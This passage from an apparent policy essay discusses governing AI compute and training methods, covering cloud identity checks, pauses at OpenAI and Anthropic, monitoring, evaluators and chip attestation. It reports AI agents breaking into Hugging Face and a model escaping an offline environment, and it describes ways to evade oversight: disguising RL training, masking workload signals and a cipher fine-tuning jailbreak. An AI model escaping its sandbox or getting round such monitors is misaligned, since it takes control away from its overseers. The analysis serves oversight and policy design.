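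A customer can also split an order among providers. Suppose a company rents 700 chips from each of 40 providers, using a different subsidiary each time. It will have 28,000 chips, but no provider will see more than 700. If it uses them to train one model, the sites have to exchange data constantly. That is slow and expensive over long distances, and it may lead BIS to treat the sites as linked. The company can run copies of a finished model without connecting the sites. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask whether a customer's capacity is spread across connected sites, but a provider can't see its competitors' customers. Someone would have to combine the providers' records to detect a split order, and BIS hasn't announced a register for doing so.

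Identity checks on cloud customers miss people who use smuggled chips instead of renting. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the low figure is 13 times the number of H100s at which the November rule begins to apply, and the median is nearly five times the number in the training run worked out above. Checks on rentals probably make smuggling more attractive, so they work best alongside inspections that confirm chips are still where the buyer said they would be.

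### What small providers would pay

The 2024 proposal would have been hardest on small hosting companies, because much of the cost doesn't shrink with the business. To use invented figures, a company with 5,000 foreign customers who each pay $10 a month earns $600,000 a year from them. Checking each identity once at $3 costs $15,000, which the company can afford. But it also needs someone to write the procedure, deal with failed checks and prepare the yearly certificate. If that person costs $100,000 a year, the salary alone takes about a sixth of the revenue from foreign customers, though it would be a negligible expense for Amazon. The company would also lose customers who go elsewhere rather than show a passport to rent a $10 server.

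A high threshold, such as several hundred advanced chips, removes most of this burden. It exempts providers with fewer chips, and a customer who wants hundreds of chips usually negotiates a contract with sales staff, who learn a good deal about it anyway. Congress could create a general duty by requiring US providers to identify any customer, American or foreign, who rents more than about a thousand advanced chips. The small foreign data centres that the November rule now covers have a heavier burden, since they have to trace owners through other countries' company registers. WilmerHale calls that rule's threshold notably low, at less than half of what the January 2025 rule let an exporter ship to a customer each year without a licence.

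### Privacy and competition

Cloud companies and their trade groups objected to the 2024 proposal partly for privacy reasons. Providers would have had to build large files of identity and payment data, which attackers could steal and governments could demand. European customers already worry that American authorities can access their data, and some people, such as a dissident who runs a private messaging service, have good reasons to rent a server anonymously. Large companies also want to keep their orders private, because a competitor could infer a lot about their plans from a sudden order for 20,000 chips.

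Heim and colleagues reply that providers need only identities, chip counts and billing records, which they largely have already, and that a duty aimed at the largest AI projects would affect few customers. This is a good answer for a rule with a high threshold, since hardly anyone rents thousands of chips anonymously, but not for one that covers every foreign account. The November rule avoids mass collection in principle, but a data centre may have to ask all its customers about their owners to find the few the rule targets. It may then have to pass some of the results to its chip suppliers, who may also sell to those customers' competitors. Independent auditors could confirm that a data centre had made its checks without giving the supplier any names, if BIS accepted their certificates.

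Providers also warn that customers will move to competitors in countries with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues made international adoption a condition of success because of this risk. The November rule partly addresses it by applying to American chips wherever they are, so a customer gains little by moving from one provider with Nvidia chips to another. A provider that uses Chinese chips may not face the same checks. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, could break US export rules, but it has little practical power over a data centre in China that buys them from Huawei.

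## Restricting a training method

A customer who has passed every identity check can still train a model on rented chips using any method. To restrict a method, a government would have to control an idea and some code, which researchers can take with them when they change jobs.

Two methods caused particular concern in 2026. One is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, software scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model is an agent with live internet access, its attempts can affect other people's computers before anyone knows how it behaves. The other is using AI systems to run AI research, such as choosing experiments and writing the next model's code. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), some researchers worry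 that companies are getting close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, which they call recursive self-improvement.

### What a rule would have to define

A ban on "reinforcement learning with live internet access during training" would be easy to avoid with small changes. For example, a company could stop calling its method reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the method adjusts the weights $\theta$ in the direction

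$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right],$$

where $J$ is the model's average score, $y$ is one attempt, $R(y)$ is its score and $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model produces it. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the failures drop out of the formula. What remains points in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning on the successful attempts. So a company could let agents loose on the web, save the transcripts of those that succeeded, and train on them the next day as if they were any other data. The match is exact only until the weights change, but a company could repeat the cycle often.

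The word "live" is also unclear. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on saved copies of web pages. If it refreshed the copies every minute, the models would read almost the same pages as everyone else, but they still couldn't break into a website. The danger comes mainly from what an agent can send, so a better rule would cover any route by which a model can send data to computers outside the developer's control, including routes the developer thinks are harmless. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI kept internet connections to some services for logging and checking logins. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI's testers later found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. A rule that covered only training would also not have applied to the July attack, because it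 happened during testing.

Rules on AI-run research would have to define how much a person must do. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has written that "fully autonomous" self-improvement isn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. A company could comply with a ban on full autonomy by having an employee approve 300 experiments a day without reading them. But a ban on any AI help would cover programmers who use code completion. Regulators would do better to restrict decisions that leave a record. They could, for instance, require a named person's approval before an AI system starts a training run above a certain size or changes how a run is scored or monitored.

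### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Regulators could most easily enforce limits on a training method at the few large developers, because these companies control their own networks and decide which jobs run. Their pauses in 2026 show that they can stop using a training method, at least for a while.

| When | Company | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | OpenAI | Use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access |
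| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned RL run stayed on hold |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Its riskier RL environments, for several weeks, and outside cybersecurity evaluations |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI used the pause to better isolate its research systems and expand monitoring. Detectors now check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of the most urgent alerts,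 they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

The September pause began after a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI then set teams of its own models to look for other ways out. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), they found previously unknown software flaws but no easy route to the internet that would also have escaped OpenAI's monitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its offline policy in October. It also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI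 researcher, warned that cutting data centres off entirely would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI keeps the live internet out of the research stage because it can't yet rely on models to behave well there. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds. A regulator could require the same control, which is part of the system that runs the models and so doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

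### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (published on 28 September), that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier RL run continues. The proposal is modelled on the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run, a developer might claim that the agents can't reach the internet and support the claim with the network design and the results of attempts to break out.

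The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines, under which developers should check tasks for ways to cheat, store agents' records where nobody can alter them, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Software that scores an attempt should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions.

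The guidelines cover only RL training, so they would not apply to a research agent that designs the next model during internal use. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and its November post says only that its safety advisers "may" review its decisions. The evidence is also less mature than in aviation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the settings tested. A regulator could still require a safety case now, because an inspector can try to disprove a specific written claim such as "no route to the internet".

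No government in these sources has restricted a training method. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now appear during development, before a model has any customers, but the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

### Who can check what happens inside the companies

The accounts of the pauses come from the companies themselves. Outsiders could see that a release was late, but not which training jobs had stopped. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

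Six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, were in place as evaluators at Anthropic by mid-October, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, but can't see customer data, privileged legal exchanges or, by default, the design of the models. Anthropic can redact material in narrow categories fixed in advance but can't veto a report, and METR may say publicly that the redactions went too far. This arrangement should let METR check whether a training environment was really offline.

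Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, was a less independent choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

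OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and their reports are still to come. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, using saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records.
- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice.
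- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR may therefore see whether agents in that one run contacted outside websites, but it couldn't rule out another run elsewhere in the company. Thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and enforcing a limit on training would require that kind of check. The evaluators also have no access to the company's internal chat, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

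Earlier visits show how much depends on such terms. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that outside researchers got six days on site in total after the Hugging Face attack. In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring system and found several weaknesses. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, that the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

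AI companies fear leaks, since an evaluator may later work for a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks, who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. A public inspector bound by law to keep trade secrets would ease this problem, and a company couldn't end the inspection. Courts may obtain company records before such an inspector does, because they can order a company to hand them over. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

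### Fine-tuning services

Smaller companies often pay someone else to run their training. In 2025 OpenAI began offering reinforcement learning as a service to verified organisations. The customer supplied tasks and a way to score the answers, and OpenAI did the training on its own servers. A provider can refuse an account, examine the tasks, keep the scoring program off the internet, and test the new model before the customer uses it.

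A training provider has less control if the customer runs part of the process. Tinker, a service that the start-up Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, generates a model's answers and adjusts its weights, but the customer's own computer can run the task and calculate the score. The model being trained could therefore be browsing the live web from that computer. Tinker's servers would receive text and numbers, in which a live page looks the same as a saved one.

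Customers can also disguise their training data. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues used a fine-tuning service to teach GPT-4 a cipher, then trained it on harmful material in that cipher. The provider's checks did not identify any example as harmful, but the finished model complied with harmful requests in the cipher 99% of the time.

Refusing someone a fine-tuning account does little to restrict AI-run research, because they can ask an ordinary coding agent to design an experiment and run it on rented chips. To the agent's provider, this would look like a programmer asking for help with machine-learning code, a request students make every day.

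### Recognising a training job from outside

The company that rents out the chips may be able to recognise the job through workload classification, without reading the customer's code or data.

| Signal | First training of a large model | Answering customers | RL training of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | High, with a regular rhythm | Rises and falls with demand | Long periods of generating attempts, with bursts of weight updates |
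| Traffic between chips | Heavy and synchronised | Mostly within the group of chips running one copy | Heavy among the training chips, then new weights go to the chips generating attempts |
| Traffic with the outside | Little once the data has arrived | Requests and answers | Web traffic, if the agents' tools are live |

Early tests were promising, but they covered only known programs whose users had no reason to hide them. In 2020, Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert identified programs running on a rack of machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory from the rack's power use alone, and caught about 95% of the runs they were looking for. Two years later, Matthew Weiss and colleagues used records of processor activity on an MIT cluster to identify which type of neural network a job was training, and their best methods were right more than 95% of the time. At 95% accuracy, a provider with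 2,000 jobs a day would misjudge about 100 of them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to recognise than ordinary training because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which looks like a model answering users. The best clue is probably the repeated delivery of new weights to the machines generating those attempts. A developer could hide the training by sending updates less often, mixing it with real user traffic or running pointless calculations to smooth out the power use. All of these waste computing power, which makes cheating more expensive. AI-run research would be even harder to recognise because an agent's work looks like any other use of a coding assistant, and the experiments it starts look like anyone else's.

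Splitting the job among providers weakens the signals further. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that its DiLoCo training method, run on eight groups of machines, needed 500 times less communication than the usual approach. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by RL. Computers around the world generated the attempts, and the model was updated elsewhere, so each contributor's provider would have seen a machine running a model.

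### Chips that record what they ran

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that the chips themselves should supply evidence. In outline, his design works like this:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, in a form that the owner can't alter.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including its data, code and intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors take a sample of chips and check that every fingerprint belongs to a declared run.
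4. They repeat short stretches of training to confirm that the declared method really leads from one set of weights to the next.

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. If a secret run uses a share $p$ of the chips and they pick $s$ chips at random, the chance of finding at least one that took part is

$$1 - (1-p)^s.$$

If a training run uses 1% of the chips, checking 300 chips at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in it, provided that their list includes every chip and the fingerprints cover the right period.

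Live internet access complicates the fourth step. Inspectors could repeat a training update using the saved attempts, but they couldn't reproduce the attempts, because websites change. Showing that an agent had used only saved pages would require the network equipment to keep protected records too. For AI-run research, inspectors can use a chip to verify which calculation it performed, but not whether a person or an agent thought of it.

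The signed statements that Nvidia's data-centre chips can already produce contain much less than a history of training runs, and the October 2025 attack on protected processors showed that a determined owner might forge them. Al Ramiah and colleagues list cruder controls, such as chips that stop after a set number of operations unless they receive a new licence, or large clusters that can be shut down remotely. They accept that some of these are not ready to deploy, especially those that need hardware changes. Chips already in use would also lack the new features, so a rule that relied on those features would have a gap for years.

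### Limits on publishing research

If governments can't reliably tell who uses a training method, they might try to keep people from learning it. It is years too late to do this for reinforcement learning, because many papers describe how to train language models with it and anyone can download software for it. Secrecy could protect only new improvements, which companies already have commercial reasons to keep to themselves.

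In the United States, the First Amendment guarantees free speech, including scientific speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares requiring approval before a company trains or releases a model with classifying AI research as secret. Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold an approval requirement. The First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because they are machine instructions that people can't read. It probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, though perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university.

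A law against publishing such research would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless officials can show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" danger, which a paper on a somewhat better way to reward agents would seldom pose. Officials would have a stronger case for forbidding companies to run the method on the live internet, since that restricts what they do and leaves them free to write about it.

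Mark and Scher also expect courts to require a new act of Congress before an agency takes on either job. They worry that the usual rulemaking process is too slow for AI. The delay is a particular problem for limits on methods, because officials could take a year to amend the definition of a restricted method after a company had changed its method in an afternoon.

### Nuclear secrets, encryption and risky viruses

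The US government has tried to restrict knowledge or methods before, with mixed results.

| | Nuclear weapons data | Encryption | Risky virus research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Information about making weapons and nuclear material is secret from the moment it exists | Exporters of strong encryption needed a licence | No new federal money for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
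| Policing | Security clearances and criminal penalties | Licensing and criminal investigation | Grant conditions and reviews by the funding agency |
| Outcome | Still in force | Officials removed most controls in 2000 | Officials replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017 |

Physicists began nuclear secrecy themselves. Mark and Scher recount that in 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld results, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Congress made secrecy compulsory in 1946, but the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a bomb three years later. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb from public sources, and their design was credible. Secrecy probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but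 the difficulty of making uranium and plutonium for a bomb probably mattered more. The nearest equivalent to these materials in AI is chips, which are far more common.

The encryption rules failed because they restricted the export of software but not of printed code, a distinction anyone could exploit. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. His supporters then printed the program's code as a book, which they could export freely, and people overseas scanned it back into computers. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued the government so that he could publish his own encryption program, and in 1999 appeal judges ruled for him, finding that readable source code can be protected speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing,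 so the ruling is not binding. Companies had also built deliberately weakened encryption into products for export, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites fall back on it.

The virus pause is closest to a limit on a training method, because it defined the experiments it covered by what someone could "reasonably" expect them to produce. It began in October 2014 and stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten. In 2016 NIH decided that work on bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance and its partner in Wuhan fell outside the pause, on condition that EcoHealth report any altered virus that grew much faster than the original. NIH said in 2021 that the group had failed to report such a result promptly. The pause never covered privately funded laboratories, and cutting off research grants would hardly affect most frontier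 AI developers, which are private companies.

### Calls to slow automated research, and the objections

In July 2026, staff at AI companies published a letter asking for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Some components of these tools exist, such as OpenAI's 35-second stop control and METR's access at Anthropic, but each works inside one company. To slow several companies at once, a government would need a shared definition of automated research, a way to measure it in each company and the power to order a stop.

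A draft treaty that Scher and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 goes further. It would limit large training runs and also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods let people build a dangerous model with fewer chips. It relies on inspections, intelligence gathered by states, and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers are probably the most useful of these for detecting restricted research, since outsiders can't see an experiment on a few chips but several colleagues usually know about it.

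Critics can fairly object that such limits would also stop safety work. OpenAI uses RL to train models to be more honest, and has used AI agents to find weaknesses in its training environments. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they found less reliable than people. Regulators could exempt safety research, but they would have to judge which experiments qualify, and a better way to train an honest agent may also produce a more capable one.

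Secret programmes are a more serious problem for a treaty. A government could move restricted work to a military laboratory, and other states would have trouble proving it. They might notice tens of thousands of chips, but not 30 researchers and their coding agents looking for better algorithms. The states most worried about cheating would then have a reason to start their own secret programmes.

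Enforcement would also be unequal. Inspectors can more easily visit OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish their addresses and incidents, than a laboratory that discloses neither. If the definition were vague, an agency could also pursue a company it disliked and ignore the same practice elsewhere, as critics said Commerce had done with Fable 5. A narrow rule for every developer above a certain size, such as no outgoing connections during frontier RL training, would leave officials less room for selective enforcement. It would also address part of Adler's objection, because no company would bear the burden alone.
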